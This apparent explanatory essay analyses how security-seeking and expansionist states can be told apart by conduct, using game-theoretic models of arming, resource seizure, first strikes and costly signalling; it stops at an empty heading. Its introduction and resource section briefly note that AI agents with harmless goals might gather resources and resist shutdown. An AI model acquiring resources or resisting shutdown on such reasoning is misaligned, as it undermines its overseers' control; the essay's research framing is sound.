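# Telling fearful security-seekers from expansionists by their conduct

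## What are the two types, and when is their conduct observationally equivalent?

In international relations theory, a *security-seeker* is an actor, usually a state, that wants to keep what it has and would give up expansion if it could be sure of its safety. An *expansionist* values gains at others' expense even when it is already safe. Either may arm, seize territory and strike first, the security-seeker because it fears attack and the expansionist because it wants what its neighbours have. Foreign governments can see this conduct but not the motive behind it, which theorists call the actor's *type*. Political scientists have argued since about 1950 over how much conduct reveals about type. AI safety researchers now ask the same about AI agents, since an agent with a harmless goal might gather resources and resist shutdown for much the same reasons as an agent with a dangerous one.

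A state can expand out of greed or out of insecurity, and the word "expansionist" is usually used for both. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, therefore wrote of "greedy" and "not-greedy" states. He also distrusted the label "status quo power", because a state content with its borders may still start a war to protect them. In the strict sense, an expansionist is Glaser's greedy state, not merely one that has expanded. Glaser treated greed and insecurity as separate features, each a matter of degree, so a state can have a good deal of both.

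### What each type prefers

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, put numbers on the two types for a laboratory test of a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For a state, cooperating might mean keeping its army small, and defecting might mean enlarging it. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. Two security-seekers ("benign" types, in the paper) face this game:

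| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two expansionists ("hostile" types) face this one:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The security-seekers' game is a *stag hunt*, named after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis (1978) used in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to describe international politics. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so cooperating gives each his first choice, and only doubt about the others can prevent it. The expansionists' game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector.

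Security-seekers and expansionists differ only in whether they prefer cooperating with a cooperator or exploiting it. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploitation, and an expansionist gets the reverse. Both types get 0 when both sides defect, and both lose 1 when they cooperate and the other side defects. These payoffs stay the same when a security-seeker meets an expansionist.

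A security-seeker does not know which type of opponent it faces. Kydd defined *trust*, written t, as the probability it assigns to the other player also being a security-seeker. If the two play once, and other security-seekers will cooperate while expansionists defect, then cooperating has an expected value of 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, and defecting has an expected value of t. Cooperating is better only when t is above one half. At a trust of 40%, a security-seeker expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so it defects. The expansionist defects at every level of trust. The types therefore *pool*, meaning that they choose the same act, when trust is below one half and *separate* when it is above, even though the security-seeker's preferences are the same in both cases.

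That threshold depends on an assumption about what other security-seekers will do. If each expects the rest to defect, they will all defect, however much they trust one another's motives. Yoder and Haynes, following Kydd, set this outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other and could do better.

Theorists also dispute whether fear changes only a state's beliefs or its preferences too. In a footnote to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser argued that a pure security-seeker facing a greedy rival will value expansion as a means to safety, and so will have prisoner's-dilemma preferences instead of stag-hunt ones. On that view, the frightened state both acts like an expansionist and ranks the outcomes as an expansionist would. He reported that some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that an actor's payoffs should not change with its opponent, and he conceded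 that a more adequate treatment needs a game with several periods. For present purposes the colleagues seem to be right, because if payoffs change with the opponent, a state's "type" is no longer something stable that an observer can infer.

### Where the distrust comes from

Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it. Each group acquires more power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn, and the cycle repeats. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea in 1951. According to Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz saw a structure of conflict in which groups must "kill or perish", while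 Butterfield stressed a failure of understanding, in which people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot grasp how those intentions could look threatening to anyone else.

Most later writers use Jervis's definition of a *security dilemma*, which exists when many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Inside a country, he noted, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer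 to Berlin. Jervis called the British position half correct. Germany's fleet was an anti-British instrument, but in any quarrel the British navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

Individual weapons do not reveal which type a state is either. Booth and Wheeler observe that a shield looks defensive until someone carries it alongside a sword. The George W. Bush administration said its planned missile defences would protect against a limited attack, above all from Iran or North Korea. Critics in the countries that American missiles could target feared that the same defences could one day support a disarming first strike.

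The security dilemma depends on types staying hidden. Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's point that a world of known greedy states would be insecure and a world of known security-seekers would be secure, but neither would contain a dilemma. Glaser's 1997 article adds the qualification that a state known to be a security-seeker may still go to war to make itself safer if it is frightened enough. So for the dilemma to vanish, its neighbour must know both that the state wants only security and that it does not fear the neighbour. Jervis pointed out that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, so even a correct reading of a state's motive today may be out of date in ten years.

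### What observational equivalence means

Two types are *observationally equivalent* over a set of situations if each would produce the observed conduct with the same probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why such conduct carries no information. Write E for "the rival is an expansionist" and S for "the rival is a security-seeker". After seeing the rival arm, an observer should believe

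P(E | arms) = P(arms | E) × P(E) ÷ [P(arms | E) × P(E) + P(arms | S) × P(S)].

Suppose the observer starts with even odds, and that 95% of expansionists and 90% of security-seekers would arm in the rival's position. If the rival arms, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is an expansionist at (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 0.51, up from 0.50. If both types were equally likely to arm, the probability would not change at all.

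The observer would have learned more from restraint. Only 5% of expansionists and 10% of security-seekers hold back in this example, so seeing a rival hold back lowers the probability of expansionism from 50% to about 33%. When nearly everyone performs an act, its absence can be much more informative than the act itself. Costly signals make use of this because they are acts that one type would lose too much by performing.

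Near-equivalence also differs from exact equivalence when there are many observations. Ten independent acts, each as weakly informative as the arming above, would raise the probability of expansionism from 50% to about 63%, and 41 would raise it above 90%. Under exact equivalence, even a thousand acts would leave it at 50%. But successive acts by one state are rarely independent. A country that builds one battleship out of fear will probably build the next for the same reason, so the second ship provides less evidence than an independent act would.

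Observationally equivalent conduct gives an observer no reason to revise an earlier estimate of a rival's type. An observer who thinks a rival is 90% likely to be an expansionist, because of its ideology or history, should still put the likelihood at 90% after seeing such conduct. Jervis had noted that states often cannot read motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls that inference logically flawed, because an assessment should not change without new information. Booth and Wheeler quote the opposite advice from Barry Posen, that states must assume the worst "because the worst is possible". That may or may not be a wise rule for cautious action, but Bayes' formula does not support it as a rule for belief.

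The 90% and 95% need a basis in evidence. Mitzen stresses that people sometimes face what economists call hard uncertainty, where they cannot assign probabilities with any confidence. Estimating how many security-seekers would arm in a given position is close to that, since history offers few comparable cases and nobody has labelled them by motive.

### Three strengths of the claim

"They behave alike" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weak version does nothing by itself for a stronger one.

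In the weakest form of observational equivalence, both types would take the same action in one instance. A trading nation that wanted only open sea lanes would have built a navy like Britain's, and so would a nation bent on coercing its rivals, so an observer could learn little about British motives from the navy alone. But the observer could also look at the treaties Britain signed and the territory it took or left alone in the same years, and the two types might have differed on some of these.

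Equivalence in one situation is a stronger claim. It means that everything the actor does in that situation would be the same under either motive. In the single-round game above, with trust at 40%, both types defect and there is nothing else to observe. Watching longer does not distinguish them unless the circumstances change. At 60% trust, for example, the security-seeker cooperates and the expansionist still defects.

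The two types cannot be equivalent in every situation, because by definition a security-seeker sure of its safety would give up expansion and an expansionist would not. One could still argue that they act alike in every situation that actually arises. This is close to what *offensive realists* believe. Yoder and Haynes summarise that school as holding that, in a world without a protector, uncertainty about intentions is so hard to reduce that states must act as if they were certain of others' hostility. If so, no state is ever sure of its safety, and observers never see the two types act differently. The scholars whom Yoder and Haynes call "optimists" reply that states often do better by gambling on cooperation than by guaranteeing a hostile spiral, and that restraint can then reveal which type a state is.

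Even when a situation arises that could reveal the rival's type, the observer has to recognise it. In the game, defection is strong evidence of expansionism if the rival's trust is 60% but no evidence if it is 40%, and the observer can see neither the rival's trust nor its motive. A government that misjudges how frightened its rival is will therefore misread the rival's conduct, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

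### Reassurance or firmness

Two well-known models imply that security-seekers and expansionists call for opposite treatment. Both models go back to a 1976 book by Jervis, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them. In the *spiral model*, a state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other state, frightened or angered, becomes more aggressive, the first concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. The remedy is conciliation. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes concessions in the same hope, but the other reads them as weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it. The remedy is to be unyielding from the start. According to the course note, firmness is safest when the other state is an aggressor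 and knows that it is one.

In the course note's psychological account, spirals result from the misreading of trust described above. Governments tend to believe that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they assume that a rival has no reason to be afraid and would arm only if it were expansionist. They then revise their opinion of the rival sharply because of conduct that a frightened security-seeker would also have produced. Spirals can also occur without error. In another course note on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer prefers to keep the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and to distinguish them from the tragic spirals that come from security competition itself. In the game above, two security-seekers with a trust of 40% both defect without having misunderstood anything.

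*Fear factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies the same division to current American policy. If China and Russia are greedy states, the standard prescription is to deter them by strengthening military advantages and communicating resolve. If they are insecure, the solution is "not so simple", because measures that deter them may also frighten them. Glaser's 1992 article had already identified a case that neither model covers, the state that is both insecure and greedy. He argued in 1997 that restraint toward such a state may still be worthwhile, since the benefit of easing its fear could outweigh the loss in military strength.

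Choosing the wrong model can be ruinous, and conduct that fits both motives does not help anyone choose. Germany in 1914 is the standard example. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and provoked the First World War deliberately. Glaser pointed out that even if they are right, and the war was not primarily an accident, this does not prove that the spiral model fails in its most famous case. A critic would also have to show that insecurity was not what made Germany want the war.

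## Why would an actor that wants only safety arm, seize resources and strike first?

A security-seeker that were certain its neighbours would leave it alone would have no reason to arm, seize resources or strike first. Each of these becomes worthwhile once the danger is great enough, and how great the danger must be depends mainly on what the security-seeker stands to lose.

### Arming

A security-seeker with the stag-hunt payoffs arms when the probability that the other side will cooperate is below one half. An expansionist arms whatever the probability, so the two act alike when cooperation is less likely than not.

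This p concerns the rival's next move, so it differs from trust, which concerns the rival's motive. A government might be 90% sure that its rival is a security-seeker and still think that security-seekers in the rival's position arm half the time. Then p is 45%, and the government arms against a state it believes to be peaceful.

The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs in the stag hunt above. In general, a security-seeker cooperates when p is at least w/(w + b), where w is how much better off it is armed than unarmed when its rival is armed, and b is how much more it gains from cooperating with a cooperator than from exploiting it. Both equal 1 in the stag hunt. If w were 4, the security-seeker would need to be 80% sure of cooperation, and if w were 9, 90% sure. Jervis illustrated this with a hunter who will starve unless he eats today. The hunter is likely to chase the rabbit, even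 if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Jervis used the same reasoning to explain why Britain and Austria behaved so differently after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its own population. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, but British leaders rejected that claim. Jervis attributes Austria's more domineering conduct mainly to its greater exposure to these threats.

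### How a small fear spreads

A security-seeker may need very little reason to expect its rival to arm. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) built a model in which a tiny chance of meeting an aggressive opponent can lead everyone to arm. They credit the basic argument to the economist Thomas Schelling, who made it in 1960.

In this model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains a small advantage worth µ and the other loses d. Any government that builds also bears a cost c, which includes political and psychological costs as well as money. This cost varies between governments, and each knows only its own. Nearly all governments have a cost above µ and like mutual restraint best. The few with a cost below µ build whatever the other side does. They are the model's closest equivalent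 to expansionists, though a government might also be in this group because it enjoys the weapon's prestige or wants to please a constituency at home.

Suppose that d is 10, µ is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of governments build regardless of what they expect the other to do. Avoiding a 1.25% chance of losing 10 is worth about 0.125. Together with the small advantage from building alone, that makes building worthwhile for every government with a cost below about 0.22, or 2.8% of them. A 2.8% chance of facing a builder then makes building worthwhile for governments with costs up to 0.38, or 4.7% of them. After ten such rounds of reasoning, about half of all governments build, and after fourteen, all of them do. Both governments can complete this reasoning before either has built anything.

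Fear spreads to every government under what Baliga and Sjöström call the *multiplier condition*. If F(c) is the share of governments whose cost of building is c or less, the condition is that F(c) × d ≥ c for every c. In other words, if every government with a lower cost than yours builds, your expected loss from not building must be at least your cost of building. When the condition holds, universal arming is the only equilibrium for any µ above zero, however small. In the example, more than 98% of the governments that arm would have preferred that nobody arm.

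The condition fails when governments with low costs are scarce enough. If F(c) were (c/8)² in the example, fewer than one government in 5,000 would build in one equilibrium, although universal arming would remain possible. Fear also cannot spread in this way if one side's preferences are common knowledge. The model shows that a small fear can have this effect but not how often it does, because nobody has measured how such costs are distributed among real governments.

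Baliga and Sjöström also asked whether talking first would help. They found an equilibrium in which governments send different messages, even though each can say anything without penalty or commitment and wants its rival unarmed. The "very tough" governments, which have the lowest costs of arming and mean to arm, call themselves doves, as do ordinary governments with high costs. The "fairly tough" governments in between call themselves hawks. They care most about matching what the other side does, and sending a hawkish message lets them predict it. If both governments call themselves hawks, both hold back. If only one does, both build. If both call themselves doves, the ordinary ones hold back and the very tough ones build.

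If aggressive governments are rare enough, communication between governments reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. It does little to expose the aggressive governments, because they send the same messages as the most peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as a dovish message from a leader who did not intend to keep his word.

### Fear between states that trust each other

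In Acharya and Ramsay's model in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), two countries can defect even when each is certain that both would return cooperation and that the other is certain of this too.

The countries in this model are unsure whether military technology favours offence or defence. If attacking is easier, both countries face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and if defending is easier, they face those of a stag hunt. Each country has a private estimate of the balance, with higher numbers favouring defence. In the simplest version, one country sees the true balance and the other's estimate is off by at most a small margin, ξ. A country whose estimate is above ξ is certain that the game is a stag hunt. Above 2ξ, it is certain that the other country is certain, and above 3ξ it is certain that the other country is certain that it is certain. However high its estimate,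 though, there is some layer at which it is no longer certain.

Acharya and Ramsay proved that, under their assumptions, both countries defect in the only equilibrium, however favourable and precise their estimates. Suppose instead that countries cooperate at some estimates, and consider the lowest estimate at which either would. A country with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with a lower estimate defects, so the chance that the rival cooperates is at most one half. If the country needs better odds than that, it should defect too, which contradicts the assumption that it would cooperate at this estimate. Neither country therefore cooperates at any estimate.

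Suppose the margin is 1 and the cooperation threshold is 75%. To cooperate, a country must be at least 75% confident that its rival's estimate is not so low as to force defection, at least 75% confident that the rival is equally confident about the country's own estimate, and so on without end. Each further layer requires an estimate 0.5 higher. A country with an estimate of 10 passes the first 22 tests but fails the 23rd, so it defects.

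The result depends mainly on two assumptions. First, a country whose estimate is low enough must be certain that the offence has the advantage, so that defecting is plainly right. Second, whatever its own estimate, a country must think it likely enough that the other's is lower. In the simplest version, this second assumption requires w to be greater than b, which puts the cooperation threshold above one half. The stag hunt used earlier, with w and b both equal to 1, is exactly on the boundary, so the theorem does not cover it. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with w = 4 and b = 8, where the threshold is one third and countries with high enough estimates do cooperate. So the result applies to states that would suffer badly if a rival took advantage of them, and it may not apply to more secure ones.

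Acharya and Ramsay also let the countries talk before acting. Talk did not help in the cases they could solve: when only one country could speak and had a finite list of messages, and when both could speak but had two messages each and b was small. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, private costs give some governments a reason to say something different from the rest. Acharya and Ramsay have no general result about talk, and they allowed only talk that costs nothing. They suspect that costly signals would work in many situations. Their theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that security-seekers can never reassure one another.

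It is also unclear how literally to take the layers of belief. Acharya and Ramsay offer them as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about each other's perceptions, and think their model resembles the situation before the First World War but not before the Second. A leader who stopped after three or four layers, as most people probably would, could well cooperate at an estimate of 10.

### Arming when everyone's motive is known

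A security-seeker may need to arm even when everyone's motives are known. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), a draft paper, models two states that know each other's preferences. In each period, they choose whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and the winner of a war takes over the loser.

When both states value conquest and are patient enough to bear the cost of arming, they arm at the same pace until neither could gain by building one more unit if the other built none. They stop at three units each if an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's forces to win, and at one unit each if it needs three times as many. Even these expansionists arm mainly to deter the other from attacking.

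When a security-seeker faces a "greedy" state, neither can be predictable. If the security-seeker were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no reason to pay for an army it could not use. But if the greedy state were certain not to arm, the security-seeker would have no reason to arm either. In equilibrium each arms with some probability, and the security-seeker is usually much more likely to do so. In one of Fearon's numerical cases, the probability of arming in the first period is about 89% for the security-seeker and about 1% for the greedy state. In all five of his cases, there is at least a 97% chance that the security-seeker builds one unit, the greedy state builds none, and the race ends in peace.

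If an observer knows only that one of these two states is greedy and sees one of them arm, the observer should therefore bet that the arming state is the security-seeker, which reverses the usual inference. This conclusion assumes that the greedy state knows its rival is likely to match its buildup and that it wants arms only for conquest. Fearon notes, however, that greedy governments may also keep large armies for domestic reasons. His security-seeker also has nothing to gain from war, so the model cannot show when a frightened state would attack.

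### Seizing resources

Arms have to come from somewhere, and an actor that fears a rival may want the territory, money or materials to outlast it. The following contest is an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An actor with r units of resources faces a rival of strength k and survives with probability r/(r + k). Fearon uses a more general version of this formula for the chance of winning a war. The actor values survival at V and pays c for each unit. It wants nothing else, so it chooses r to maximise

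V × r/(r + k) − c × r.

It should keep acquiring resources until one more unit adds no more to its expected value than the unit costs. That happens when Vk/(r + k)² = c, which gives

r = √(Vk/c) − k.

With a rival of strength 25 and a cost of 1 per unit, the results are:

| Value of survival (V) | Resources acquired (r) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50% |
| 400 | 75 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 475 | 95% |

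An actor that cares enough about survival thus acquires 19 times its rival's strength without any desire to dominate. If it can gain resources without giving anything up, it never stops acquiring them, because each additional unit makes it slightly safer and no finite amount makes it perfectly safe. Arguments that AI agents would seek resources rely on similar reasoning. Jervis observed that states differ in how much they will give up for extra security. After the First World War, France gave up more for security than Britain did, kept a larger army and followed a more belligerent policy.

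The contest becomes worse when the rival is another security-seeker making the same calculation. If both value survival at 100, they settle at 25 units each, and each has a one-half probability of surviving. If both value it at 10,000, they settle at a hundred times as much, 2,500 units each, but the probability is still one half. Both would be better off if they could agree to stay at 25, but either could then improve its own chances by acquiring more.

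A little greed can lead an actor to acquire as many resources as a strong wish to survive would. Suppose an actor values survival (V) at only 100 but also values each unit of resources at 0.75 for its own sake. A unit that costs 1 then has a net cost of 0.25, and the actor acquires 75 units. A pure security-seeker with V = 400 also acquires 75. The two would acquire equal amounts against a rival of any strength, because the amount depends only on the rival's strength and the ratio of V to net cost, which is 400 for both. If units cost 2 instead of 1, the security-seeker would acquire about 46 and the greedy actor about 20. At any price below 0.75, the greedy actor would acquire resources without limit.

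Like many contest models, this one leaves out the decision to attack. It treats a struggle for survival as certain, when a real actor might face only a small chance of one. It also holds k fixed when the actor expands, though seizing resources usually alarms the neighbours or creates new borders to defend. In the history that Jervis describes, one expansion often led to another for this reason. Once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour. To protect the sea lanes to India, it had to keep rivals out of South Africa and later Egypt, and those places then needed protection too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new area to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways were getting further from India.

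Countries that are not self-sufficient must worry about whether imports will continue in wartime. Before the Second World War, Japan's most important trading partner, the United States, was also a possible enemy. Jervis thought the fear of losing supplies partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia. He argued that this motive would have disappeared if an international authority could have guaranteed Japan's access to supplies. Japan also had other motives, however, and the invasions alone do not show how much this one mattered.

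Jervis argued that when commitments, strategy or technology make expansion the only route to security, status-quo powers "must then act like aggressors". They would gladly give up expansion in return for guarantees, but they expand because nobody is offering any. If this is right, security-seekers and expansionists cannot be told apart by their conduct for as long as those conditions last.

Jervis gives the example of France in 1799. Its government, the Directory, wanted to protect the Republic from invasion and keep its satellite regimes in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, and it sought no new conquests. But it believed it could do this only by attacking, and by defeating one or more members of the enemy coalition quickly enough to break the alliance apart. Jervis commented that France's motive made no difference to its neighbours, since France had to go to war unless they could offer it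 another way to be left in peace.

France is a less clear case than Jervis suggests, because the satellite regimes were recent gains of the Revolution. France was fighting to keep what it had just taken, so it is a security-seeker if one considers only its conduct from 1799, but it looks more like an expansionist if one includes the few years before. Any expansionist can pass for a security-seeker in this way once it has what it wants.

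### Striking first

Schelling called the fear behind many first strikes the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Even if neither side wants a war, one may consider striking because the other might. The other knows this and so has more reason to strike, which in turn gives the first side more reason. Jervis compared this situation to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon.

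Suppose that an actor loses 10 if it is struck, loses 4 if it strikes first and prevents the other side's attack, and loses nothing if peace continues. Let q be the probability that the other side is about to attack. Waiting has an expected loss of 10q, so a security-seeker strikes when q is above 40%. An expansionist that gains 3 from a successful strike has a net loss of only 1, so it strikes when q is above 10%. The two act differently only when q is between 10% and 40%. Below that range both hold back, because even the expansionist expects to lose more by striking than by waiting, and above it both attack.

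The range narrows as the stakes rise. If the loss from being struck were 100 instead of 10, with the other numbers unchanged, the security-seeker would strike above 4% and the expansionist above 1%. When an attack would be close to annihilation, even a security-seeker may strike on a slight suspicion, so motive makes little difference. But an expansionist that gained more than 4 from striking would attack even if it saw no danger.

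A security-seeker's estimate of q depends partly on how frightened it thinks its rival is. Suppose two security-seekers, A and B, face the costs above, and B comes to think there is a 50% chance that A's estimate has passed 40%. B must then put the chance that A will attack at 50% or more, so B should strike, even if A's estimate is only 20% and A has no intention of attacking.

Theorists disagree about whether such a spiral could occur between rational opponents. In a note in his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon mentions Schelling's argument and the political scientist Robert Powell's claim that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. If both sides know that both prefer peace, it is hard to see what would start the fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small chance of meeting an opponent who would act anyway can be enough. Schelling offered another explanation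 in a model of false alarms, where either side may attack by mistake because of a faulty warning system.

Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk cannot solve the problem when a faulty warning system causes it. They also don't claim that talk would prevent wars in which the advantage of striking first is large. A player that would attack even if it expected no attack has to be deterred, not just reassured. When fear of attack is the main problem, reassurance can lower q directly. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew perfectly well it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis read this as an attempt to show that the Americans had no reason to strike first.

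Preemption also requires that a state expect to lose less by striking first than by waiting to be attacked, which depends on weapons as well as fear. When defence has the advantage, a state that expects an attack does better to prepare for it than to waste its forces on an offensive. Jervis found both situations at the start of the First World War, though the governments and their motives were the same on land and at sea. The armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so they rushed to attack. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, so each prepared to defend itself.

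Even when nobody expects an attack, a long armed peace may become expensive enough to make war attractive. Fearon extended his arms-race model by adding a cost for maintaining weapons after they are built. A state that defeats its rival no longer has to pay for the forces that deterred that rival. This saving would give even a pure security-seeker a reason to fight if it outweighed the costs and risks of the war. Fearon had not worked out the extension fully.

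### How often fear has these effects

Jervis argued that security-seekers can protect themselves without imitating expansionists when defence is easier than attack and other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Rosato (2026), by contrast, argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He bases this on the logic of the competing theories and on the historical record from 1871 to 1990.

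If Rosato is right that nearly every great power would compete, then competing reveals almost nothing about a great power's motive. Even an unbroken record of competition would not by itself prove that fear was the cause, because a world of expansionists would produce the same record. But Rosato allows that great powers compete more or less intensely. Two states may both arm, for example, but one may stop much sooner, and an observer might still learn something from that difference.

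## Can a security-seeker prove itself by a costly act?

When a security-seeker arms out of fear, it gives its rival a sound reason to fear it more. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) derives this from a model in which each of two states is unsure whether the other is greedy and how much the other fears it. Each gathers intelligence about its rival, then decides whether to build weapons and whether to attack. The intelligence is sometimes wrong, which leaves some security-seekers afraid of a peaceful rival. In one equilibrium, greedy states and fearful security-seekers build weapons, and only trusting security-seekers do not.

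Suppose half of all security-seekers are fearful. Every greedy state builds arms but only the fearful half of security-seekers do, so by Bayes' rule a buildup raises a 50% estimate that the rival is greedy to 67%. In Kydd's model, then, a government grows more suspicious even when it correctly judges how frightened its rival is, though governments may well misjudge this, as psychological accounts of the spiral hold.

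The same reasoning offers a way out, because a state that holds back in this equilibrium shows that it is a security-seeker. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially damaging, are the most likely to signal this by not building arms. He added in a note that a concession must carry enough military risk to persuade, because an aggressive state would also make one that had no military value. But the risk can't be so great that a peaceful state could not accept it.

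### The two-round game

According to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), security-seekers can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy actors to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Kydd modelled this as a two-round game and returned to it in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes later adapted the game for their laboratory.

Two players play the game in the payoff tables twice, without knowing each other's type. A factor α multiplies every first-round payoff, so when α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second. The first round might be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty. After the first round, each player sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again.

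Nobody has a reason to pretend in the second round. Expansionists defect, and security-seekers cooperate if they now trust the other side enough. But an expansionist may cooperate in the first round in order to exploit a trusting opponent in the second. Trust and α together determine which of four equilibria results:

| Equilibrium | Conditions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative pooling** | High trust, low α | Both types cooperate | Security-seekers cooperate, expansionists defect |
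| **Mixed** | Low trust, low α | Security-seekers cooperate, expansionists sometimes do | Security-seekers sometimes cooperate, expansionists defect |
| **Separating** | Low trust and middling α, or high trust and high α | Security-seekers cooperate, expansionists defect | Security-seekers cooperate with those that cooperated before |
| **Competitive pooling** | Low trust, high α | Both types defect | Both types defect |

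Competitive pooling is the world that offensive realists describe, in which nobody dares to cooperate and nobody learns anything. In cooperative pooling, both types cooperate in the first round, so an observer learns just as little. Suppose that trust is two thirds and α is 0.4. An expansionist that cooperates in the first round gets 0.4, then an average of 1.33 in the second from exploiting the security-seekers it meets. If it defected at once, it would get 0.8 and then nothing. It therefore cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, when the stakes are higher.

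### How much must be at stake?

The separating range comes from comparing what a player gives up by cooperating in the first round with what it gains in the second round as a result.

If the types separate, a player that cooperates in the first round will earn 2 in the second round from each security-seeker it meets and 0 from each expansionist, or 2t on average. Both types gain the same amount, because a security-seeker values mutual cooperation at 2 and an expansionist values exploitation at 2. A player that defects in the first round gives up this gain, since security-seekers will no longer trust it.

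The cost of winning the prize does depend on type. By cooperating instead of defecting, an expansionist gives up α whatever its opponent does: it gets α instead of 2α from a cooperator, and −α instead of 0 from a defector. A security-seeker also gives up α against a defector, but it gains α against a cooperator. Its expected cost is therefore α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t). The types separate when the prize is worth the security-seeker's cost but not the expansionist's:

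α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t ≤ α.

So the expansionist refuses to imitate if α ≥ 2t, and the security-seeker cooperates if α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t), for t below one half. If trust is one third and α is 1, the prize is worth 0.67. An expansionist would have to give up 1 to win it, so it declines, while a security-seeker would give up only 0.33 and accepts.

Kydd concluded in his 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, that security-seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The inequality bears him out for these payoffs, since its upper limit is always above its lower one. But simple arithmetic from the model shows how little room there is when trust is low:

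| Trust | Lowest α that separates | Highest α that separates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range narrows because a security-seeker's advantage comes from meeting cooperators. When it expects to meet almost none, it loses nearly as much by cooperating as an expansionist does. At 10% trust, it loses 80% as much as an expansionist, and at 1% trust, it loses 98% as much.

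When trust, t, is above one half, a security-seeker expects to gain from cooperating in the first round, so it will cooperate however high the stakes are. But expansionists then have more to gain by waiting, and they hide their type unless α, the weight of the first round relative to the second, is at least 2t. At 90% trust, the first round would have to matter at least 1.8 times as much as the second before an expansionist would reveal its type.

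To choose the right stakes, a government must also know how much its rival trusts it. If the two rounds matter equally, the types separate at any trust between 25% and 50%, so a rough estimate is enough. If α is 0.22, they separate only when trust is between about 9% and 11%. At 8% the security-seeker does not dare to cooperate, and at 12% the expansionist will imitate it. A government is very unlikely to be able to estimate its rival's trust that closely, let alone find a concession of exactly the right size.

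Kydd's guarantee also assumes, as Yoder and Haynes spell out, that both types lose equally when a rival exploits their cooperation. This is reasonable if the loss is territory, because a country's borders are the same whatever its motive. It is less obvious if the loss is peace of mind, or if an expansionist cares so much about gains that it will run risks a security-seeker would not. If the security-seeker's first-round loss to a defector is more than (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the expansionist's, where t is the level of trust, no stakes separate the types. When trust is one third, separation remains possible as long as the security-seeker's loss is no more than twice the expansionist's. When trust is 10%, a loss 23% larger is enough to rule it out.

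### Too cheap or too dangerous

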